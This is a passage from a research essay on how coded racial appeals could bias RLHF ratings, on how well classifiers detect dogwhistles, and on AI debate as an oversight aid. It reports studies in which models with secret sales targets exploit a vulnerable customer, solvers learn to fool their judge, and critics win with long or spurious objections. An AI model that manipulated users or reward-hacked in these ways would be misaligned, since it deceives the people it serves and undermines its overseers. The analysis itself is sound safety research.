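This is the most direct evidence that noticing bias is not enough to protect people from it, but it is weak. The comparison involved fewer than 200 people, and Fisher and colleagues say it may have lacked the statistical power to find a difference. They also point out that people recognised the bias only after the conversation had begun. Those who happened to get the most slanted replies had more reason both to change their minds and to suspect bias, which could hide a protective effect of noticing. The 54% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people thought the neutral version was biased, since someone guessing between yes and no would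 be right half the time.

Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't refute Mendelberg. She expects people to resist a racial cue because acting on it would violate a norm they hold. A Democrat who realises that a chatbot is conservative violates no norm by agreeing with it about veterans. The finding is a better guide to coded appeals that violate no strong norm, such as appeals to nationality or professional pride.

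Fisher and colleagues also found that the three versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in their use of persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority. The versions did raise different considerations, and the conservative one, for example, talked more about security and defence. A rater looking for manipulative techniques would therefore have had little reason to rate the biased versions lower.

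### What a rating measures

Raising some considerations instead of others can change a rating because people often don't have a settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat RLHF as a problem of measurement, like those that survey researchers have studied for sixty years. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences and that their ratings report them. Ghafouri and colleagues divide actual ratings into four types:

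- Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it.
- Some form an opinion on the spot from whatever is on their mind.
- Some misread the task or the answer.
- Some report a real preference.

Racial priming mainly affects opinions that people form on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's view that a person holds many considerations about a subject such as welfare, some favourable and some not, and answers a question using the ones that come to mind. On this view, a coded phrase could change the answer just by bringing resentment to mind more often.

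This makes it hard to say what it means for a cue to bias a rating when the rater had no fixed opinion beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues give a workable answer. A model can reasonably learn from variation that arises because a person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions, but it should not learn from variation that merely follows surface wording or the order of the answers. By that standard, a rating is biased if the rater would have judged the same argument differently had it been expressed in equivalent words.

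Wording can change a rating by a large amount. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, raters scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's scores for them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. These results come from only three pairs of requests, none of which contained a racial cue, and they do not show that coded wording moves ratings in a consistent direction.

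A common check on raters is to show them the same item twice. In one dataset, a rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot returned the greeting. Repetition exposes unreliable ratings like these but not priming, because a rater who always favours the coded answer is consistent. To detect priming, developers would have to show the same rater a coded and a plain version of the same argument, some time apart.

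When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests, because these raters tended to see less harm. Part of the link between inconsistency and seeing less harm may be arithmetic, since someone who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

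### Who recognises the code

A coded appeal that most raters miss may be obvious to the people it targets, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sap and colleagues found that Black raters considered anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts. Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Those who thought that hate speech harms its targets were more likely to call the posts racist (a correlation of 0.53). However, many of these posts were openly prejudiced, so raters needed little special knowledge to recognise the prejudice.

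Knowledge may matter more when racism is less obvious. *The Marley Hypothesis* compared Black students at two historically Black universities with white students at a midwestern university. The white students perceived less racism, both in single incidents and in society, and were worse at telling historical facts from fiction. Their weaker knowledge of history helped explain why they perceived less racism. This suggests that people can learn some of the ability to spot racism, but it doesn't prove that history lessons would help, because the students differed in more than race and knowledge.

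*Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Joel Martinez asked 306 Black, Latino and white participants to rate how racist tweets were. The tweets ranged from calls for violence against immigrants to coded talk about national security. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people disagreed as much within each racial group as across the whole sample. They agreed mainly that aggressive language was more racist, so they probably agree least about polite hints. Differences in political ideology and symbolic racism, a measure similar to racial resentment, explained part of the disagreement.

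Choosing raters by race is therefore an unreliable way to find people who recognise a code. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing pools of easily recruited raters with panels that match the public on several demographic traits, but acknowledges that such quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". A demographic mix is still useful because the same phrase can affect Black and white readers differently, as White found with "inner-city". But to find raters who recognise codes, developers would do better to test for that ability directly, with examples whose history is well documented.

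### What majority voting discards

Even if some raters in a pool recognise a code, their objections may not affect the model's training, because developers often collect several ratings of the same answer and keep the majority verdict. The table shows how often objections to a coded answer form the majority, assuming each rater independently has the same chance of recognising and reporting the code.

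| Chance that a rater reports the code | Majority of 3 report it | At least 1 of 3 reports it | Majority of 5 report it | At least 1 of 5 reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% | 16% | 83% |

Adding raters makes a majority less likely to notice the coded appeal, but at least one rater more likely to. Acting on every objection causes false alarms, however. If five raters each independently object to 5% of harmless answers, about 23% of those answers will receive at least one objection. A single objection is therefore a good reason to review an answer again, but not to reject it outright.

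Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how keeping or discarding disagreement among raters affects a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender, and the raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. They then trained seven models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. The figures below are the average change in the toxicity of the models' answers after training.

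| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Kept the majority verdict | −0.158 |
| Kept one rater's verdict | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous verdicts | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging worked almost as well, so the main mistake seems to be discarding the minority's ratings. If four raters give an answer 1 out of 5 for toxicity and one gives it 5, majority voting gives a score of 1, while averaging gives 1.8.

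Averaging ratings may lose more information with coded appeals than it did in this experiment. Four mildly uneasy raters who score an answer 2, and a fifth who scores it 1, also produce an average of 1.8. A developer who sees only the average can't tell mild general unease from one person's recognition of a code. Ali and colleagues studied toxicity, which is usually easier to see than a coded appeal, and used GPT-4o-mini to measure it, so their experiment can't show how much this difference matters.

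### Training, time and guidelines

More time may help raters, and Jakesch and colleagues found some support for this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by 0.38 when they wrote for less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. But participants chose their own pace, and those who hurried may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Extra time also does little for raters who don't know the code, because they can't learn what other people associate with "inner city" by rereading it.

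Training can teach raters what coded phrases mean, at least for codes that the trainers know. General education about AI is less certain to help. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI were less influenced on one type of topic, but the other results were weaker. People who describe themselves as knowledgeable may also differ in other ways. Raters who know about AI might expect a chatbot to be biased and still not know what "inner city" suggests.

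People who write rating guidelines can ask raters for their own opinion or tell them to apply a rule. Asking for opinions preserves disagreement, but it also lets attitudes activated by a cue affect the ratings. A rule narrows the task, for example to marking any mention of a group or place that is unnecessary to the argument. Raters could do this without knowing how a phrase had affected them, and sometimes without knowing what it meant. But they would also mark many innocent phrases, and a strict rule might lead a rater who recognises a new code to ignore it because it isn't in the guidelines.

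Developers could instead keep the ordinary preference and add a separate question, such as whom the rater thinks the programme would mainly benefit. Raters' replies would provide some of the information about their beliefs that Lang and Forré's method requires. Asking this question before raters compare the answers might bring race to mind, as Mendelberg suspects happened with Huber and Lapinski's questions about racial attitudes. Asking it afterwards leaves the preference unchanged, including any bias, but lets developers check whether raters who thought of a particular group preferred different answers from those who did not.

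## How well classifiers detect coded language

How much an automated classifier can help human raters depends on what it has to find. Looking up a word already listed as a code is easiest. Deciding whether a word with an ordinary meaning is coded in a particular sentence is harder, and finding an unlisted code is harder still. Cues that lie in the choice of an example or picture are the hardest to detect, because the text may contain no suspicious word.

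Studies of coded-language detection mostly report precision (the share of a program's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of coded texts that it flags). A program that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

### Looking up known codes

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dogwhistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They used it to test Perspective API, a toxicity detector. They took 237 hateful sentences with the group's name left blank and filled the blank with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dogwhistle. The sentences scored as much less toxic with a dogwhistle than with a slur or an ordinary group name, although the rest of the wording was the same.

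A developer who penalised a model for high scores on such a detector would therefore favour coded appeals over open ones, as do raters who object only to open ones.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what the dogwhistles meant. It gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of answers when they didn't hint that there was one, and in 54.3% when they defined dogwhistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. It did better on politicians' vocabulary than on internet slang. In a small follow-up test, GPT-4 correctly explained "inner city" in a remark by the politician Paul Ryan about men "not working". Language models therefore probably recognise well-documented political codes best.

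### Telling coded from ordinary uses

A match with a glossary doesn't show that a word is coded. When Mendelsohn and colleagues searched speeches in Congress for the name "Willie Horton", they found that the members who used it in 1988 were very conservative, but that those who used it soon afterwards were more liberal. Many of the later speakers were presumably criticising the campaign advertisement about Horton, and a program that only looked up the name would have flagged them too.

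*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do better. The models and 62 Mechanical Turk workers judged the same 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The models' results come from the version of the test that included some solved examples.

| Task | Workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
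|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a dogwhistle | 66.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Pick it out | 49.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Say what it means | 47.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

The models beat the workers on every task, so even in 2024 a program could have pointed out known codes to raters who would have missed them. But a model that correctly reported that a text contained a dogwhistle sometimes picked out the wrong words, usually provocative ones that were not coded.

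Kruk and colleagues told GPT-4 which word to look for and what its coded meaning was, then gave it ten sentences containing the word to sort. They repeated the request several times and kept only the answers that never changed. This raised precision to as much as 96.2%, but missed more coded uses. Applied to 100,000 texts from Reddit and Congress, the method flagged 16,550 uses as coded. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and judged 85.3% correct, or 89.4% if they included words with a coded meaning other than the one in the glossary.

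Most of the remaining errors came from people talking about a code rather than using it. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the United States would turn its "terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". She invoked the anti-Muslim association of "terrorist" to object to it. The same error would affect a check on a chatbot's answers, because an answer explaining why "inner city" can be a dogwhistle has to contain the phrase.

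### Finding codes nobody has listed

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave programs a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection of posts and had them look for the rest. One standard method, Word2Vec, treats words as similar if they appear in similar surroundings. On a scale from 0 to 100, its best F-scores were 5.9 on Reddit posts, 1.9 on posts from the far-right site Gab and 2.5 on Twitter posts. (These scores give extra weight to precision, to save reviewers' time.)

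Sasse and colleagues then built a system that finds posts similar in meaning to those with known codes and extracts suspicious phrases from them. It scored 2 to 20 points higher than earlier methods but is still far from reliable. Some versions first discard posts that a hate-speech detector classifies as harmless. This filter makes sense on Gab, but in a chatbot's answers it would discard the polite arguments about welfare where a covert cue is most likely to appear.

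Language models can use context to recognise coded words without a list of them. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Meta's Llama 3.3 was best at recognising in-group words, with F1 scores of 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. Incels was easier partly because its users build many words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

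Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of Incels words when given only the word, but 90.3% when also given ten posts that used it. The equivalent figure for Stormfront was 73.5%. Context did little for acronyms such as "KLASP", a Ku Klux Klan motto, whose letters can't be worked out from the surrounding sentence. Context could also be misleading. "Apache" refers to a transphobic joke, but all ten posts given to the model were about real helicopters. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models won't produce it, which may also leave models less able to understand it.

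In a less hostile example, some customers writing Chinese restaurant reviews on Google Maps hide complaints in praise so that the owner or a translation program will miss them. "Newspaper eat", for instance, is a literal translation of characters that sound like "not tasty" in Chinese. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested five models on such reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 score, 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B had the best precision, 80%, but missed more than half of the coded reviews.

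Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, later gave models a general guide to codes instead of a list. The guide describes 11 ways of hiding a meaning, such as respelling a word, using emojis or giving an innocent phrase a new sense. They tested it on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and 800 of the Chinese reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts each model classified correctly.

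| Model | Social media, no guide | Social media, with guide | Chinese reviews, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 70.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 62.9 |

The guide helped most with codes that follow a rule, such as replacing letters with numbers. GPT-5.4 caught 95% of posts that used these codes with the guide and 59% without it. But the guide also caused more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 marked the exact coded words, its precision fell from 79% to 71%.

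Even with the guide, GPT-5.4 had its lowest recall, 71%, on ordinary expressions with a new, socially agreed meaning. Similarly, on the Chinese reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 score of 0.74 on strings of gibberish but only 0.47 on normal phrases that stand for similar-sounding ones. Codes that look strange are easier to find than codes that look like normal language, such as "inner city". Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but the order of difficulty may well be the same.

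### When almost every text is innocent

These tests contain far more coded language than a developer would find in ordinary outputs. About 45% of the posts in the test by Firoozfar and colleagues were coded. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews that they had not selected for suspicious phrases and found coded language in 19 of them (0.35%).

The rarer coded language is, the less a classifier's flags can be trusted. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is coded, and that a classifier catches 80% of coded outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would flag 80 of the 100 coded ones and 1,998 of the other 99,900, so only about 4% of its 2,078 flags would be right. The classifier would be 98% accurate overall, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

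The next table shows the share of flags that are right when the classifier catches 80% of coded outputs.

| Share of outputs that are coded | 2% of innocent outputs flagged | 0.1% of innocent outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 44% |

The Chinese dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. If Wan and colleagues tested the models on the full set, DeepSeek-V3.2 must have wrongly flagged about 3% of the innocent reviews. If it performed equally well on the unselected sample, it would find roughly 15 of the 19 coded reviews and wrongly flag about 167 others, so only 8% of its flags would be right. It might do better in practice, because the researchers chose some of the dataset's innocent reviews for their suspicious wording, and most of the errors may be among those.

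A classifier with many false alarms can still save work. In the worked example, reviewers could read only the 2,078 flagged outputs, which include 80 of the 100 coded ones, and skip almost 98% of the total. This helps only if the reviewers recognise the code. Running a second classifier on the flagged outputs would remove some false alarms, but probably fewer than its error rate suggests, because the phrases that misled the first would often mislead the second.

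The rarity of coded outputs also makes it hard to tell whether training has made them more common. If training doubled their share from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the share that the classifier flags would rise only from 2.08% to 2.16%. To detect that change at two standard errors, a developer would need about 270,000 outputs from each version of the model. A developer could generate that many, but training also changes a model's style, and if that raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 2.08%, the flagged share would rise by about the same amount.

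### What the labels measure

All of these scores depend on somebody's labels being correct. Suppose that annotators recognise the code in 30% of coded texts and label the rest innocent. A classifier that copied their labels perfectly would miss 70% of the coded texts but get a perfect score when tested against those labels. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out, because people with the same gaps in their knowledge will miss the same codes. The two annotators of the Chinese reviews agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded, but Wan and colleagues still think they missed some codes, particularly new ones that weren't in any of their word lists.

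Labels can also mark innocent language as coded. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. "Bankers" can be an antisemitic code, but it usually means people who work in banks. "Baby mama" comes from African American English and became a racist dogwhistle when other people took it up. A developer who penalised every use of the listed terms would make a model worse at discussing finance or urban poverty, and would treat some Black users' ordinary speech as a warning sign.

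There is a deeper problem for anyone worried about priming. The researchers who made these datasets were not all looking for the same thing:

- de Kock and colleagues asked experts whether a word would make them more inclined to think that the writer belonged to the forum.
- Wan and colleagues counted only meanings that the writer had deliberately disguised.
- Firoozfar and colleagues looked at how a writer had hidden a meaning, regardless of the reason.

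None of the three datasets records whether the wording changed readers' judgements. A classifier could do well on all three and still be unable to tell which of two arguments about food stamps would bring racial resentment to mind. A definition that requires deliberate disguise would also exclude a phrase that a model uses only because raters preferred it.

### Pictures and examples

In the Horton advertising, the racial cue was a photograph. Davidson and Wu (2015), in *Measuring Implicit Racial Priming with Automated Text Analysis*, wanted to study such cues without first deciding which advertisements were racial appeals. A word list was of little use because campaigns rarely mention race openly. A classifier trained on hand-labelled advertisements would have reflected the labellers' disagreements about what counts as an appeal.

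They instead used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. They applied it to the text of television advertisements from the 2000 and 2008 elections, and had Mechanical Turk workers record the race of the people on screen. They compared advertisements on the same topic that did and did not show people from racial minorities. If campaigns combined code words with images of minorities, the code words should have been more common in the advertisements that showed minorities.

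Davidson and Wu found no sign of coded language in the words that accompanied minority faces. These were ordinary words, such as "federal" and "never" in advertisements about immigration and "teacher" in those about education. Minorities appeared more often in places where more of them lived, and in advertisements about education and children's health insurance, perhaps because candidates wanted to seem inclusive. Charlton McIlwain and Stephen Caliendo had also found that recognisable code words were rare in campaign advertisements.

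Davidson and Wu's finding, which they call preliminary, is a useful warning against relying on phrases like "inner city", but it is weak evidence that implicit appeals are rare. Their method treats every minority face alike, although Valentino and colleagues found that flattering and unflattering pictures of Black people have very different effects. A few menacing advertisements could therefore go unnoticed among many friendly ones. The comparison would also miss a word such as "welfare" if it suggested race to viewers regardless of what was on screen.

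When a chatbot answers in text, its choice of examples can work like the photograph. An answer about benefit fraud might mention a particular neighbourhood or a woman with a particular first name. One such answer wouldn't show bias, because any example has to be about someone. Bias would show only across many answers, if the examples of fraud came from one group and the examples of hard work from another. A classifier that reads one answer at a time can't detect this pattern, but a count like the one Davidson and Wu made could.

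### Grading manipulation

Some researchers have tried to detect manipulation in general, which might catch coded appeals without a list of codes. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues had 15 models act as customer service assistants with secret sales targets. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a target, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

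Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies and tested whether a program could detect from the conversation alone that an assistant was exploiting a customer's situation. Classifiers they trained for this were right 79% of the time. General-purpose language models that answered a question about the reply averaged at most 62%, in tests where half the replies were exploitative and guessing would score 50%. Human annotators also agreed less about exploitation than about whether the assistant was pushing an option (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

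These replies should be easier to detect than coded appeals, which give a respectable reason and leave a less respectable one unsaid. Here the assistant openly mentions the customer's money troubles as a reason to accept the worse deal.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that warns people about a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The warnings relied on the chatbot's own record of the tactics it planned to use, which would not exist outside an experiment. Detecting the tactics without that record worked little better than chance, with a kappa below 0.11. *CogManip* (2026) scores conversations for 15 manipulation strategies and adds up the scores. Four of the 13 models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had totals well above the rest. These totals can rank models by how often they use known strategies, but a model with a low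 total might still use a strategy that isn't among the 15.

It is also unclear how well these counts measure influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India discuss health, finance or public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour, and results from one region did not always hold in another. Counts of coded phrases could mislead in the same way, since a rare phrase may strongly affect certain readers while a common one has no effect.

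### Codes that arise in training

If a model learns to use "inner city" because raters reward it, a detector built on human language has a reasonable chance of finding it, since people have written about the phrase for decades. Human codes leave traces because insiders use them among themselves and outsiders explain them in articles and wikis. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 recognised some dogwhistles only because its training data included such explanations. A cue that became common because it slightly raised approval would be harder to find, because nobody would have used it deliberately or written about it.

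*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) found that the more heavily people disguise their words to escape detection, the harder their message is to understand. A covert cue avoids this tradeoff because readers don't need to decode it, so it can be written in plain English. Detectors that look for odd spellings or nonsensical phrases would miss it.

In the sales experiment, Jiang and colleagues' classifiers still detected exploitation by models they hadn't been trained on, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. By analogy, a classifier trained on racial codes might detect them in a new model's answers but miss an appeal to doctors' professional pride.

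A developer can look for new codes without a glossary by comparing a model's word use before and after training, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama 3.2. The comparison would list any phrase that became much more common because raters approved of it. The list would also include "nuanced" and many other harmless words, and the text alone would not show which entries had gained approval by appealing to a prejudice.

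## Making hidden appeals explicit during oversight

A second AI system could warn the person judging an answer that one of its phrases may appeal to a prejudice. Political candidates already accuse their rivals of making such appeals, but the accusations work mainly on people who hold the norm that the appeal violates and who believe the accuser. In a debate between two AI systems, each would have a reason to look for these appeals in the other's answers.

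### An opponent who can point out a bias

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no better objection, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know about passports, because each system has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case.

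When two AI systems debate before a human judge, training rewards the winner. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy is to give true and useful answers, since an opponent can expose a misleading one. The systems may use any argument, including pointing out biases that might mislead the judge. Suppose one argues for cutting a welfare programme and mentions "inner city" families. The other could reply that many recipients live elsewhere, and that the phrase makes many readers think of Black people.

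The result depends on the judge. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust will discount the phrase, and systems trained on that judge's verdicts will use it less. Another judge may be happy to have the bias confirmed, and systems trained on those verdicts will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that makes good judges better and bad judges worse. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two, but call this only an intuition.

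An opponent wouldn't have to convince every judge. In the worked example of the selection argument, the code stopped raising overall approval once about 29% of raters noticed it. But an accusation can also annoy people. If judges who reject it approve of the coded answer 62% of the time instead of 58%, the code gains 12 points among them instead of 8. It loses 20 points among judges who accept the accusation, so about 38% have to accept it before the code stops raising overall approval (12 ÷ 32).

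### The résumé test

Irving and Askell also propose testing how debate affects racial bias. Their proposal builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned white- or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed an applicant's chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell suggest asking people, after a few steps of debate, whether they would call an applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might look so obviously racist that it would dissuade at least some judges from discriminating.

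This test only requires people to agree that an applicant's name shouldn't affect whether they get an interview. Nobody has to know which applicants deserve one. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the employers in the original study did not know they were in an experiment, whereas judges in a debate would know and might be on their best behaviour.

A debater could also exploit the name without mentioning it, since the judge has already seen it. For example, the debater might question whether the applicant would "fit in", which could hurt applicants with one set of names more than those with the other. Researchers should therefore compare the gap in callbacks between the two sets with and without debate. If applicants with white-sounding names got 10 more callbacks per 100 without debate and 4 more with debate, debate would have removed more than half of the bias, but if the gap grew to 15,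 debate would have amplified it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether debate helps people who lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate helped, and human judges did better than AI ones. But few people have strong feelings about the plot of a story they haven't read, so the experiment largely didn't test whether debate helps judges who have strong feelings about a question.

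*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people did have strong feelings, COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both used sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Consultancy is closer to ordinary RLHF, where nobody challenges the answer a rater is reading. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after each procedure.

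| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The improvements they report, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the one for sceptics is not statistically significant. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions.

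Sceptics gained as much from debate as everyone else, which is encouraging. However, they started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their scepticism can't have misled them much on these claims. The experiment is therefore a fairly weak test of whether debate can correct a bias.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made little difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

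That 16-point gain probably overstates what the judges learned. Their accuracy started below 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised it by almost 9 points. The percentages also imply that only about 90 people were in this condition, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges an initial belief that was either true or false. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its belief was true (from 91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (from 13.1% to 8.1%). This is the amplification that Irving and Askell feared. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when its belief was false. Carro and colleagues had instructed the judges both to argue from their assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may differ partly because the models handled these conflicting instructions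 differently.

Letting several judges discuss a debate did little to improve their accuracy. Human groups were correct 63.0% of the time before discussion and 62.2% afterwards. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer switched to the wrong one 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right. If only one judge in a group recognises a coded appeal, it would be safer to record that judge's verdict before the others can argue against it.

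These experiments concern factual claims, and the debaters argued mostly about evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that emotional techniques were rare. A judge who learns that a study contradicts a claim about masks can weigh that fact, but someone who learns that "inner city" suggests race has to decide whether the phrase influenced them, which is harder to check.

### Critics who learn to win

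The debaters in the studies by Rahman and Carro were not trained on the judges' verdicts, so they had no chance to learn the judges' weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave their debaters that chance. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The researchers used mathematics problems because a program could check the final answers, but the system being trained never saw the results.

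A single model played two roles. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

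(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The two-point improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. That matters more because a developer training a model to argue about welfare can't measure accuracy and so can't know when to stop training.

However, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this but made them somewhat less clear. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critics learned to win with spurious objections.

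When the subject is coded language, a spurious objection could be a false accusation of racism. If such accusations persuade judges, training will make them more common, and the critic will be using one of the judge's prejudices or loyalties against another. A word limit wouldn't prevent this, because an accusation fits into one sentence. Developers would do better to require the critic to name the suspect phrase and suggest a replacement that leaves the argument intact. They could then check whether the phrase affects anybody.

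A critic also needs to know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues report that using debate to label rewards helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI critic probably meets this condition for well-known dogwhistles, since even 2024 models beat crowd workers at spotting them. But if a cue became common during training, a critic built from the same model may know no more about it than the judge does.

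### When people disagree about the answer

In 2023 Tom Davidson proposed training AI systems to find manipulation and explain it to people. An explanation is more useful than a bare warning because the reader can assess it. But the system has to learn what a correct explanation looks like. Researchers can teach it this when they have planted the manipulation themselves, as Jiang and colleagues did when they gave customer service assistants secret sales targets. For an ordinary argument about immigration, researchers have no known correct explanation to train it on. If people reward whichever explanation they find most convincing, the system may learn to give convincing explanations instead of correct ones, and so mislead the people it was meant to help.

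In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can make progress, and that this could take several decades. Philosophy matters here because calling an argument manipulative implies some standard for a good argument, and people disagree about that standard on moral and political questions, as well as about the answers.

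A speaker might remind voters that recent immigrants would receive a new benefit. Someone who thinks a state owes more to its citizens than to others will consider this relevant, while someone else will call it an appeal to prejudice. An AI system can explain the disagreement, but it would have to take a side to identify which of them has been manipulated.

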